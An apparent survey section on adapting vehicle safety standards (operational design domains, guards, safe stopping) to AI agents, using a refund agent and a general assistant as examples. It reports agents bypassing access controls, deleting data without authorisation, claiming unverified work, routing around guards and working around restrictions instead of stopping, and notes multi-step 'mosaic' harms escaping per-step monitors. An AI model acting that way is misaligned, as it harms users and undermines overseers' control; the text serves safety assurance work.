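*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable to assess without an operational design domain (ODD), because the model has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for all purposes. A developer who wants to offer a model in many fields should therefore assess the risks of each intended use separately.

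This argument is strong for a model's total risk but weaker for a single hazard. The safety cases for general-purpose models discussed earlier limit the harms a model may cause rather than its uses.

Khlaaf proposes five categories for an AI system's ODD:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the users and other people involved, including those who label data or review outputs
- the "vector", or attack surface, meaning the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as its training data or its interface
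- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or language
- assets, such as money, data and computing power

Assessors go through the categories for each hazard and look for harmful combinations. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier represent some groups poorly, so the classifier is more likely to miss cancer on darker skin. For the refund agent, the same exercise might reveal that it refuses more valid claims from customers who write imperfect English. A vehicle's ODD has no category that would prompt an engineer to check for this.

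However, these categories are more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. The Olympic Park ODD sets a wind speed above which the vehicle must not run. A list of protected characteristics sets no comparable limit for the refund agent, and the shop could not reasonably restrict the agent to customers of one nationality. Khlaaf also leaves estimating probabilities to later work. A certifier could use the categories as prompts, much like those in UL 4600, but would still need an ODD that an agent can check its situation against while running.

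### A domain made of world states

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition closer to that need. It defines the ODD as a subset of all the world states an agent could reach, containing only those in which the agent has been certified to act.

Bensalem and colleagues describe each state along five dimensions. The physical dimension includes obstacles and layout, the perceptual one includes visibility and working sensors, and the contextual one includes time of day and access restrictions. These three follow vehicle practice. They add governance, meaning who has authorised what and where particular policies apply, and social context, such as privacy and restricted roles.

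In one example, a caregiver sends a care robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. The robot could physically enter it, but that would take the robot outside its operational design domain (ODD), so the system blocks that part of the plan.

Inside the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets how much freedom the agent has: its level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. On a normal day, the refund agent might decide requests alone, use its payment tool and handle 40 emails before a person looks at a sample. During a product recall, the agent would still be inside its ODD, but the shop could limit it to drafting decisions, remove its payment tool and have staff check every email.

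#### Three layers of checks

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can keep an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They propose three layers:

| Layer | When it acts | What it checks for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the agent observes the world | Whether the plan matches the caregiver's request, the rules and ethical limits |
| Operational | After the system estimates the state of the world, before the agent acts | Whether the robot is inside its ODD, and how much autonomy it may have |
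| Functional | During the action | Whether the robot keeps its distance from people and limits the force of its arm |

Under its contract, each layer guarantees a result with some probability if its assumption holds, and that result is the next layer's assumption. A check made before the robot sets off cannot detect that Room 15 has closed, so on its own it would have to rely on a guess or forbid almost everything. Checking only during the visit would be too late to stop an unauthorised plan.

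This is a convincing case against relying on one check, but having three checks depends on how Bensalem and colleagues categorize safety. Their functional layer mainly concerns physical motion, which doesn't apply to the refund agent. The closest equivalent for that agent would be code that confirms each payment went through exactly once. The general assistant gets new information from every page it opens, so the checks on its plan and surroundings would have to repeat throughout a task. Bensalem and colleagues do allow for revised plans and extra layers.

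#### The probability that all three layers hold

Suppose the user, operational and functional layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The probability that all three work is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

The layers fail on 5, 10 and 8 per cent of runs, so at least 77 per cent of runs succeed, even if no two layers ever fail on the same run. This bound does not assume that the layers fail independently. Improving the other layers may not make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's success rate drops to 75 per cent, the bound falls to 62 per cent, and raising both of the others to 99 per cent brings it back only to 73 per cent.

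A more precise calculation uses each layer's success rate on the runs that passed the earlier layers. With illustrative rates of 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional one, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857.

Bensalem and colleagues give another formula, which takes the simple bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. They mistakenly call it a tighter lower bound. In their example it gives 0.830, above the exact value of 0.826 that they calculate from the same failure rates. The formula counts a run as safe when all three layers fail, so a certifier who relied on it could overstate an agent's safety.

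The figures are illustrative, not measured on a real robot, and they are far too low for the refund agent. A 23 per cent failure rate would allow up to 230 failures in 1,000 requests. The simple bound guarantees no more than 10 failures only if the three layers' failure rates add up to 1 per cent or less.

#### Open problems and objections

Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents. Standard statistical methods assume independent samples, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. The uncertainty in each layer's estimate also adds to the uncertainty in the total. If several layers use the same language model, they may fail together, and the simple bound can then overstate the risk so much that a system that meets its target cannot be certified.

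Conditions also drift after certification. Under an ordinary contract, any violation of the assumption voids the whole guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation, but this requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another. Engineers can measure this for speeds and times, but not adequately for the meaning of a plan written in ordinary language. The architecture also covers only single agents. In a system with several agents, one could mislead another, so the designers suggest a further layer that traces each instruction to a verified person.

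Bensalem and colleagues answer four objections. Some researchers would train safety into the model instead, which Bensalem and colleagues consider a useful addition but unlikely to replace certified contracts. Others would prefer guarantees that are simply true or false. Bensalem and colleagues agree that these are better where achievable, but reply that language models behave unpredictably and sensors are imperfect. The third objection is that running three checks takes time, so they limit the proposal to agents that have time to deliberate. The fourth is that a layer that blocked every action would count as safe. They have no theory of this trade-off, though they cite a system that stopped nearly all attacks without losing much usefulness. The refund agent's safety case already deals with this last problem by limiting wrong refusals as well as wrong payments.

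### Deriving a domain from records

Experts normally write an ODD before development, but they may not know how all the conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives an ODD from recorded conditions.

Each recorded condition receives a score of 1, which falls towards 0 with distance from it. For a new condition x, the method combines the scores from all N records:

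α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If x scores 0.5 against two records and 0 against the rest, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-back records, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar conditions, such as 10 per cent.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions it accepted were inside the true ODD. But with the 10 per cent setting, it recognised only 59 per cent of the valid conditions for the vertical-movement part and 46 per cent for the horizontal-movement part. The records did not cover large areas of the true ODD.

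The method finds where data are plentiful, which may not be where the system is safe. If the refund agent's records include a month in which fraudsters used a new trick, the derived ODD will include those emails, and it may exclude a valid but unusual complaint. The shop could still use the score to flag emails that look unlike past ones, if it can turn emails into numbers whose distances reflect how similar the emails are. For the general assistant, a log would record what users have asked for so far, which is a poor reason to treat those tasks as safe.

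### Showing that the tests cover the domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data for an AI system to cover its whole ODD. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate this coverage for a system that tells pilots how to change their vertical movement to avoid other aircraft.

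The team divided each variable, such as the difference in altitude, into small ranges, which made 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then removed combinations that could not plausibly lead to a collision. For example, a plane that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute can change its altitude by about 533 feet in the ten seconds before the aircraft are closest. Adding the 100 feet that count as a near-collision, the team could ignore any aircraft more than 633 feet above or below at the start of those ten seconds.

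This left 76,416 combinations. The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.62 per cent. A large number of tests can therefore leave most of an ODD untested, and the method is most useful for listing the missing combinations. Stefani and colleagues say that their reductions preserve all safety-relevant combinations, but that holds only if the other aircraft flies level, as assumed.

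The shop could make a similar count. Suppose it classifies emails by four kinds of complaint, three numbers of orders (one, two, or more than two), four price bands, three payment methods, and whether it has sent a replacement. That makes 288 combinations. If the ODD allows only emails about one order with no replacement sent, 48 combinations are inside it. For the other 240, the shop needs to show only that the agent passes the email to staff.

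Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Under their method, each of the 48 combinations would count as covered after a single test, whether or not the agent behaved correctly. The method also excludes categories that have no natural order or scale, which rules out "kind of complaint". Two emails in the same category can be worded so differently that the agent handles one well and misreads the other.

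Test data should also occur in realistic proportions. The same team examined this in a follow-up: Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that EASA asks for representative data without setting numerical thresholds. They recommend a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

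D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the expected share of each kind of case, and Q is its share in the tests. Suppose 70 per cent of refund emails concern damage, 20 per cent late delivery and 10 per cent disputes, but the shop's tests are split 90, 9 and 1 per cent. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.21. This is "moderate" on the team's suggested scale, which is a guideline rather than a regulatory limit. At that level, neglected cases need more tests, so the shop should add disputes.

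This calculation needs a credible P. The shop can count last year's emails, but the maker of the general assistant would have to predict what users will ask for.

### An ODD for the refund agent

PAS 1883's categories can describe a software agent's operating environment if scenery is taken to mean the systems the agent uses, environmental conditions the state of those systems, and dynamic elements the people and their messages. The limits below are invented.

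| Category | The agent may work when | Check while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | It uses only the refund mailbox, the order database and the payment system | Access permissions |
| Systems | The order is less than 90 days old, the refund is 200 dollars or less, and the shop has not sent a replacement | Database lookup, if the records are correct |
| State of the systems | All three systems respond, and the order data are less than an hour old | Automatic test and time stamp |
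| State of the systems | No more than 20 requests have arrived in the past hour | Counter |
| People and messages | The email is in English | Language detector, with some errors |
| People and messages | The sender is the buyer | Matching address, though someone else may be using the account |
| People and messages | The email concerns one order | Count of order numbers, which misses orders described only in words |
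| People and messages | The complaint is about damage, late delivery or a wrong item | A judgement about what the email means |

Most of the entries have an objective measurement, as ISO 34503 requires. The last one does not, because the agent has to interpret a complaint before determining whether to handle it. Using the same model for that decision would be risky. Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which leading language models missed 12 per cent of requests outside their domain, and 71 per cent when someone had altered the requests to deceive them. A separate classifier would help, but the shop would have to measure its errors too.

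The shop can tolerate some uncertainty here because its firmer limits still apply. If the agent mistakes a complaint about a rude courier for one about damage, it can wrongly refund only one recent order, and only to the account that paid for it.

### An ODD for the general assistant

| The assistant may work when | Check while it runs |
|---|---|
| It uses only the browser, email, command line and payment card | Access permissions |
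| It uses only accounts that the user has connected | Access permissions |
| It spends no more than 500 dollars a month | The card issuer's limit |
| It changes files only in one folder | The operating system |
| It takes no more than 50 actions before the user reviews its work | Counter |
| The web pages mean what the assistant takes them to mean | None that is reliable |
| Its actions affect only people who would accept them | None that is reliable |
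| The task is one that it can do safely | None, without a list of tasks |

Nearly all the entries with reliable checks concern what the assistant itself can access or do, which places them in what Bensalem and colleagues call the autonomy envelope. A vehicle's ODD mostly describes its surroundings, such as rain, light and road type, which the vehicle or its operator can measure. The assistant can stay within all its permissions while the conditions around it make its next action dangerous. For example, it can keep to its spending limit while buying from a fraudulent shop.

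The meaning of a web page is hard to check because its visible features do not determine it. A button marked "Confirm" may save a draft on one site and accept a year's contract on another. Software can check a site's address against a list, but someone must first have added the site. A block list would have kept Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the Philadelphia police site only if someone had foreseen that a model inventing practice tasks might go there.

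It is just as hard to tell whom an action will affect. The assistant can count the addresses on an email, but a recipient may forward it to 400 people. Editing a shared spreadsheet may change the figures used to calculate a stranger's pay. Bensalem and colleagues' governance and social dimensions allow the ODD to cover these problems, but their robot works in a building where the staff know which rooms are private. No institution keeps track of what is private across everything a general assistant can reach.

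ISO 34503 treats the ODD of a level 5 vehicle, which can drive anywhere, as unlimited, and applies mainly to levels 3 and 4. The general assistant resembles a level 5 vehicle, with the added difficulty that its function is open-ended too. Its maker could follow Khlaaf's advice and write a separate ODD for each use. For booking trains, the ODD might name three ticket sites, require a fare below 150 dollars and allow the assistant to proceed only if the payment page has the same structure as during testing. Software could check all of these conditions, and the maker would have a manageable set of pages to test. A request to book on a fourth site would be outside the ODD, even if the assistant could probably have done it.

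## Open-ended tasks: when the function is not fixed in advance

The operational design domain (ODD) for a train-booking assistant works because the maker has already chosen the assistant's task. The ODD does not specify that task, and a general assistant's user chooses a task with each new request, after the assessor has finished.

### Conditions and function

A robotaxi has one function, which is to take passengers where they want to go. Rain, darkness and roadworks make that job harder without turning it into a different job. Conditions and function can vary separately:

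| | Limited conditions | Open conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | The refund agent, which decides refund requests from one mailbox | A level 5 car, which could drive on any road |
| Open function | An assistant that does any task its user sets, but only with the files in one folder and no internet connection | The general assistant |

A narrow ODD therefore does little to define the function. The assistant confined to one folder could translate a letter, remove duplicate photographs or work out a child's dose of medicine from a saved leaflet. All three tasks fall within the same ODD, but a mistake in the dose could poison the child.

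### The argument against applying the standards

The case against using the vehicle standards for such an agent runs as follows:

1. Under both standards, engineers assess a system against a function they know.
2. Nobody knows a general agent's function at the time of assessment, because users choose the tasks later.
3. A system's hazards depend on its function.
4. The maker therefore cannot finish the hazard analysis before release.

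Both standards assume that the system's function is known. ISO 21448 has "intended functionality" in its title, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists specification and design as the first activity in that standard. UL 4600 defines a safety case as showing that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

Researchers have met the same obstacle with robots that take spoken or written instructions. According to *ARGOS* (2026), tools that use language models to automate hazard analysis typically start from a fixed list of functions, such as "Navigate" and "Lift", and look up the risks of each. This fails when a user's instruction creates behaviour not on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make a similar distinction for software. Engineers can predict the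 hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings. For a general-purpose system, they would have to consider every function it might perform and everywhere someone might use it.

### How fixed is driving?

One reply is that driving is less well defined than it sounds. Koopman and Widen stress that public roads are an open world, where a car meets objects and events that its training did not cover. It also faces choices that nobody specified. A human driver who sees a large building on fire a few blocks ahead might take another route to avoid the traffic, while a robotaxi might drive on and get in the way of the fire engines. Koopman and Widen add that designers cannot work out every such requirement in advance, because some will depend on future court decisions. Their proposed definition of a safety case drops the words "for a given application in a given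 environment".

So a known function does not guarantee a complete specification, even for cars. But engineers can still ask what a careful driver would have done near the fire, and they can use traffic law and the example of millions of drivers to answer. For AI systems with specific functions, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend imagining how a careless or malicious person would do the same job. They think Microsoft could have used this method to foresee what happened to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Hostile users taught it to post racist messages within a day.

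The method only works if there is a specific job to imagine. An agent that handles tax records might be compared with a careful bookkeeper, and one that uses a command line with a careful system administrator, but a general assistant has no single human counterpart. Its maker could describe its function as "carrying out the user's instructions", but that gives an engineer almost nothing to analyse, because it covers both emptying a spam folder and emptying a bank account. The comparison with open roads shows only that engineers can work with an incomplete specification when they know what the vehicle is for.

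### Hazards that recur across tasks

The claim that hazards depend on the task is easier to challenge, because an agent changes the world mainly through its tools, and many tools do one of a few things, such as deleting, paying, publishing or sending. Deleting the wrong file is a hazard whether the user wanted to tidy photographs or repair a program.

The large number of possible tasks is weak evidence that an agent cannot be certified. An assistant that has 50 tools and takes ten steps, with one tool at each step, can combine them in 50¹⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁷. Testing them all is impossible, but so is listing every driving scenario, because speeds and distances vary continuously. Engineers handle this by grouping scenarios. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report the view that an emergency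 system needs even fewer distinctions, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. For agents, it matters more whether a few stable classes cover most hazards than how many tasks are possible.

The best evidence comes from coding agents. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub problem reports about AI coding tools. They confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use and rated 326 of them as high or critical severity. The table lists the six most relevant types of failure, with a judgement of whether an assessor could recognise each without knowing the task. One incident can belong to several types.

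| Type of failure | Incidents | Recognisable without knowing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the user's instructions | 221 | No |
| Destroying data or code without authorisation | 134 | Partly: software can detect a deletion, but not always whether the user wanted it |
| Bypassing access controls | 100 | Mostly, by comparing actions with permissions |
| Losing track of earlier instructions or the state of the work | 89 | No |
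| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | Often, by comparing the claim with a log |
| Leaking passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | Mostly, if software can identify the data |

Some classes of hazard recur, which supports analysing hazards by kind of action. But whether an action falls into the largest class depends on what the user asked for. One user told an agent to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. Editing that file might have been right under a different instruction.

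Even when a class of hazard is familiar, its severity may be hard to judge in advance. Another agent set up an enterprise-grade database, at $375 a month, for a small development project. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. The agent's maker could have listed "spending too much" as a hazard, but it could not have known that $375 a month was too much for this project, because the same price might be cheap for storing a bank's customer records.

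These figures do not show how often agents fail, since users chose what to report. The agents all did programming work, so a general assistant could add classes of failure that programmers never encounter. Still, the figures suggest that the maker of a general assistant could write a useful list of hazards before release, though it would often have to leave the severity and likelihood blank until it knew the task.

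### Hazard analysis after release

Vehicle makers also continue their hazard analysis after release, because both standards require them to learn from vehicles in use. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 presumes that the maker has removed unreasonable risk by the time of release, while UL 4600 allows for considerable uncertainty about whether the maker has done so. Under both standards, the later analysis corrects a safety argument the maker has already made.

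With a general assistant, some of the analysis would have to happen between the user's request and the first irreversible action. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, before acting, the agent consider what could happen if it carried out all the proposed actions, what could happen if one of them failed, and whether the result would break a policy. This is a small hazard analysis at run time. However, if the model that made the plan also reviews it, the review is likely to miss a misunderstanding in the plan.

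Another possibility is to write new safety rules for every task and have software enforce them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get such rules. A model could write them, which would bring back the unreliability that the rules were meant to remove, or the user could write them precisely for every request, which few people would do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one benchmark for a related task, only 25 to 34 per cent of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language preserved the meaning.

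Learning from use is more reasonable where mistakes do little harm. If the assistant writes a bad draft in a private folder, the user can correct it and the maker can learn from the correction. Use is a poor way to discover that the assistant sometimes deletes the only copy of a file, because the user may not be able to recover it.

The argument against transferring the vehicle standards to software agents is too strong, because neither standard requires a final list of hazards at release. But the maker still needs some fixed function or limit to start from. It can get one by certifying particular uses, certifying a guard around the agent, or restricting what the agent may do in any task.

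### Certifying each use separately

Khlaaf favours a separate assessment for each use, on the model of type certification for aircraft designs, and considers it unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. The results of one assessment do not automatically carry over to another use, because the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different fields.

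The general assistant's maker might certify it for specific uses, such as booking trains, sorting tax records and tidying photographs. Each use would have its own function, hazards and tests, and perhaps a human baseline. Bloomfield and Rushby think hazard analysis is feasible for systems with specific functions, including agents that make travel arrangements. A narrow use also removes some hazards. In their example, a medical advice system doesn't need to query its model about making chemical weapons, so its designers can make such queries impossible. Similarly, the assistant doesn't need a command line to book a train.

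Hong and colleagues found indirect evidence that a fixed function makes safety rules easier to write. They reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for the safety and security of agents. Of the 25 benchmarks for agents in a single field, 5 included rules for the whole agent that an engineer could check, such as one forbidding an airline's agent to cancel a booking if the customer has already flown part of it. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents included such rules. The review covers only what researchers have written down, and they may have been able to write more. A fixed function is also not enough by itself, since 20 of the 25 single-field benchmarks had no such rules.

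Certifying each use separately would require many assessments. If each use took an outside reviewer ten days, 40 uses would take 400 days, and the assistant would still have to refuse any request outside those 40. Some requests also involve more than one use. "Book me a train to the interview and tell Anna I can't make lunch" involves both travel and private correspondence. Some part of the assistant would have to decide which certificates applied, and a wrong decision could send a request to a version that nobody had tested for it.

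The comparison with aircraft is weakest here. An inspector can examine an aircraft's physical design, and a new engine is hard to overlook. A use such as "booking travel" is only a description, which can expand to include visa applications and travel insurance without any change to the software. The certificate would therefore have to define the exact limits of that use.

### Certifying a guard around the agent

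Bloomfield and Rushby would rather place little trust in the AI and surround it with "guards", simpler software that can check and override it. In one example, AI flies an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays. The assessor does not need to know the purpose of the flight, because the guard's function is fixed even if the AI's is not.

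This works less well for a car. A guard that has to recognise pedestrians and road signs will probably need AI, which makes its perception difficult to assure too. A guard without AI can take cruder actions, such as braking when radar detects an obstacle, but it may brake too often or too late. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several simple guards, each for a very small operational design domain, or "micro-ODD". One guard might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and another might use cameras and adjust the speed on a highway. A separate detector would recognise the situation and choose the guard.

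For the general assistant, the maker could build one guard for each tool:

- A payment guard checks the amount, the payee and the month's total. Its ODD consists of payment requests that state all the necessary details in a known format.
- A file guard keeps a copy of anything the assistant deletes or overwrites.
- An email guard holds any message to a person the user has never written to.

Choosing the right guard is easier here than in a car, because the software can detect which tool the assistant is trying to use. The command line is an exception, because a single command can delete files, send data over the internet or install a program that does either a week later. The maker could remove the command line or run it on an isolated copy of the user's files, where commands cannot reach the originals or the network.

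The guards could not identify the purpose of an action. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into guards cannot assure a general-purpose AI, because applying the rules correctly requires an accurate understanding of the situation. A guard may detect a request to rewrite a text without being able to determine whether the person is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. Similarly, the payment guard can limit how much money is lost, but it provides no evidence that the assistant spends the money sensibly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers of general-purpose models provide ways for other companies to add their own checks once the use is known.

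Researchers disagree about how much guards reduce an agent's usefulness. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, in which guards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Hong and colleagues got a better result by enforcing explicit rules with ordinary code. When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, agents broke them in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. With the code in place, the agents stopped breaking those rules and completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked agent received a clear message and could try a permitted alternative. Nobody has replicated the study that Dantas and colleagues describe, but its result is a good reason to test the agent and its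 guards together.

### Limiting the kinds of action

The maker could also leave the tasks open and restrict what the assistant may do in any of them. A guard would usually enforce these restrictions, but the certificate would be based on a list of permitted actions that an assessor could read.

Ordinary code can enforce many rules about an agent's actions. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent, and that nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as whether a refund above 50 dollars has approval. The requirements for medical records came from AI models rather than a hospital, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

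Other rules depend on judgement. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and it is hard to write code that determines what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule perfectly, but a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble" would get nothing.

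All three of these agents worked in one field, where a tool for cancelling tickets does only that. The general assistant's tools have broader effects, so its limits have to be blunter, and each one removes something that users may want:

| Kind of action | Possible limit | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Files go to a bin that only the user can empty | Immediate removal of private files |
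| Pay | Only payees the user has approved, up to 50 dollars each time | Booking an unfamiliar hotel unaided |
| Send | Messages to new recipients remain drafts | Writing to 300 landlords in one afternoon |
| Publish | The user approves every post | Running a shop's social media account unaided |
| Run commands | Only on an isolated copy of the user's files | Repairing software on the user's own computer |

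Three of these limits rely on the user's approval, and a user who has to approve 300 messages will probably stop reading them. The maker would then need evidence about how carefully the user reads messages before approving them.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Bellay and colleagues call these "mosaic" actions, such as harmless-looking tasks that together make up a cyber-attack. The general assistant might find a neighbour's address, read the dates of the neighbour's holiday on a public page, and put both into a message to a street group that the user often writes to. Each step could pass its own check, but everyone in the group would learn from the message when the house will be empty. Dantas and colleagues found that current methods for monitoring agents give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences, so a certifier could not yet rely on them to catch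 this.

Limits on the assistant's actions also don't prevent harm from its answers. To work out a child's dose of medicine, the assistant only has to read a leaflet and reply. It doesn't delete, pay for, publish or send anything, but a wrong dose could still put the child in hospital. For a use like this, the maker would need to assess the accuracy of the assistant's answers separately, or make it decline such requests.

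A certificate for the general assistant could combine these methods by making two kinds of claim. The first would cover every task, for example that the assistant cannot spend more than 500 dollars a month or permanently delete a file. The second would cover only named uses, such as booking trains on three sites, and give the assistant's success rate for each. A user who asked for help with an unlisted task, such as contesting a parking fine, would know that the spending and deletion limits still applied but would have no assurance that the assistant's legal argument was sound.

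## Leaving the operating environment and stopping safely

A certificate for named uses protects the user only if the assistant recognises when it has gone beyond them. A task can start within those uses and later move outside them. For example, if all three approved ticket sites are down, an assistant booking a train may switch to a resale site.

Koopman and Widen point out that safety engineers often relied on human operators to keep older machines within their limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. Without an operator, the system itself has to detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD). It also needs a safe response to unexpected changes in conditions, such as a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast.

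A system that cannot safely continue its task usually moves to a stable state called a minimal risk condition. A car typically stops at the roadside or in its lane. The name is misleading. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE International's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if that risk is not as low as possible.

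### Features missing from training

Koopman and Widen consider recognising the limit of the operating environment even harder than stopping safely. A learned system may ignore a safety-relevant feature that its training data did not capture. If few people in the data wore yellow, the system might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It might also treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic and drive through it.

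The refund agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and gave her daughter an electric shock. The email meets every condition in the shop's ODD, so the agent may treat it as an ordinary damage complaint and issue a refund. The shop would then miss a report of an injury from a product it is still selling.

This argument is somewhat weaker for language models than for a car's object detector, because the text used to train language models covers electric shocks and most other things a customer might mention, but not the shop's private facts, such as last week's decision to withdraw that lamp.

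### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what followed from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car dragged her 20 feet while pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition.

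Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, yet the software never detected that she was trapped. The car stopped because a slipping wheel triggered a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A crude check on the car's own motion limited the harm after its perception had failed. A similar check could help a software agent, such as one that halts the agent when an account balance does not match its record of payments.

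The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Koopman argues that a car should not move after such a collision until it has located everyone nearby, and that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have wanted cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic.

Cruise then submitted a crash report that omitted the dragging. According to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026), this set off events that led to the suspension of Cruise's permit and eventually to General Motors closing the company.

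### Stranded robotaxis

Waiting can also cause harm. Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings of robotaxis in San Francisco, including one that apparently began when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network.

A larger case followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and sent a surge of these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some replies, and waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

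These cars had recognised an unusual situation and asked for help, as Koopman would want. This plan failed because one event put many cars in the same position at once. To fix this, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

The refund agent's ODD has the same weakness. It excludes any hour with more than 20 new requests, so if a product recall brought in 1,000 emails overnight, nearly all of them would go to staff. Handling them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours.

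Regulators no longer accept that a stopped car is always safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2026), told developers in July that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters. It called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". New California rules, described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and, if officials ask, to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes. Nothing comparable exists for software agents, so a stranger who receives dozens of unwanted messages from somebody's general assistant has no number to call.

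### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Restrictions and corrective actions had already followed similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

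A freeway that is inside a car's ODD one evening can be closed the next. Waymo had identified at least 13 earlier entries into closed sections. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports two explanations from NHTSA, that the software failed to detect the closure signs or that it prioritized avoiding other hazards. It is unclear whether either explanation applies to the November incidents.

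Better detection would help with missed signs, but it would do little for software that treats a closure as one consideration among several. The second problem resembles Anthropic's incidents of October 2026, in which models worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A maker can avoid this problem by enforcing the most important limits in code that the model cannot override.

Stopping late is also a poor option on a freeway. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops inside a construction zone may be in the workers' way. Ideally, the car should recognise a closure before entering it. Similarly, an agent has its best chance of stopping safely before its first irreversible action.

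### Measurements of whether agents stop or ask

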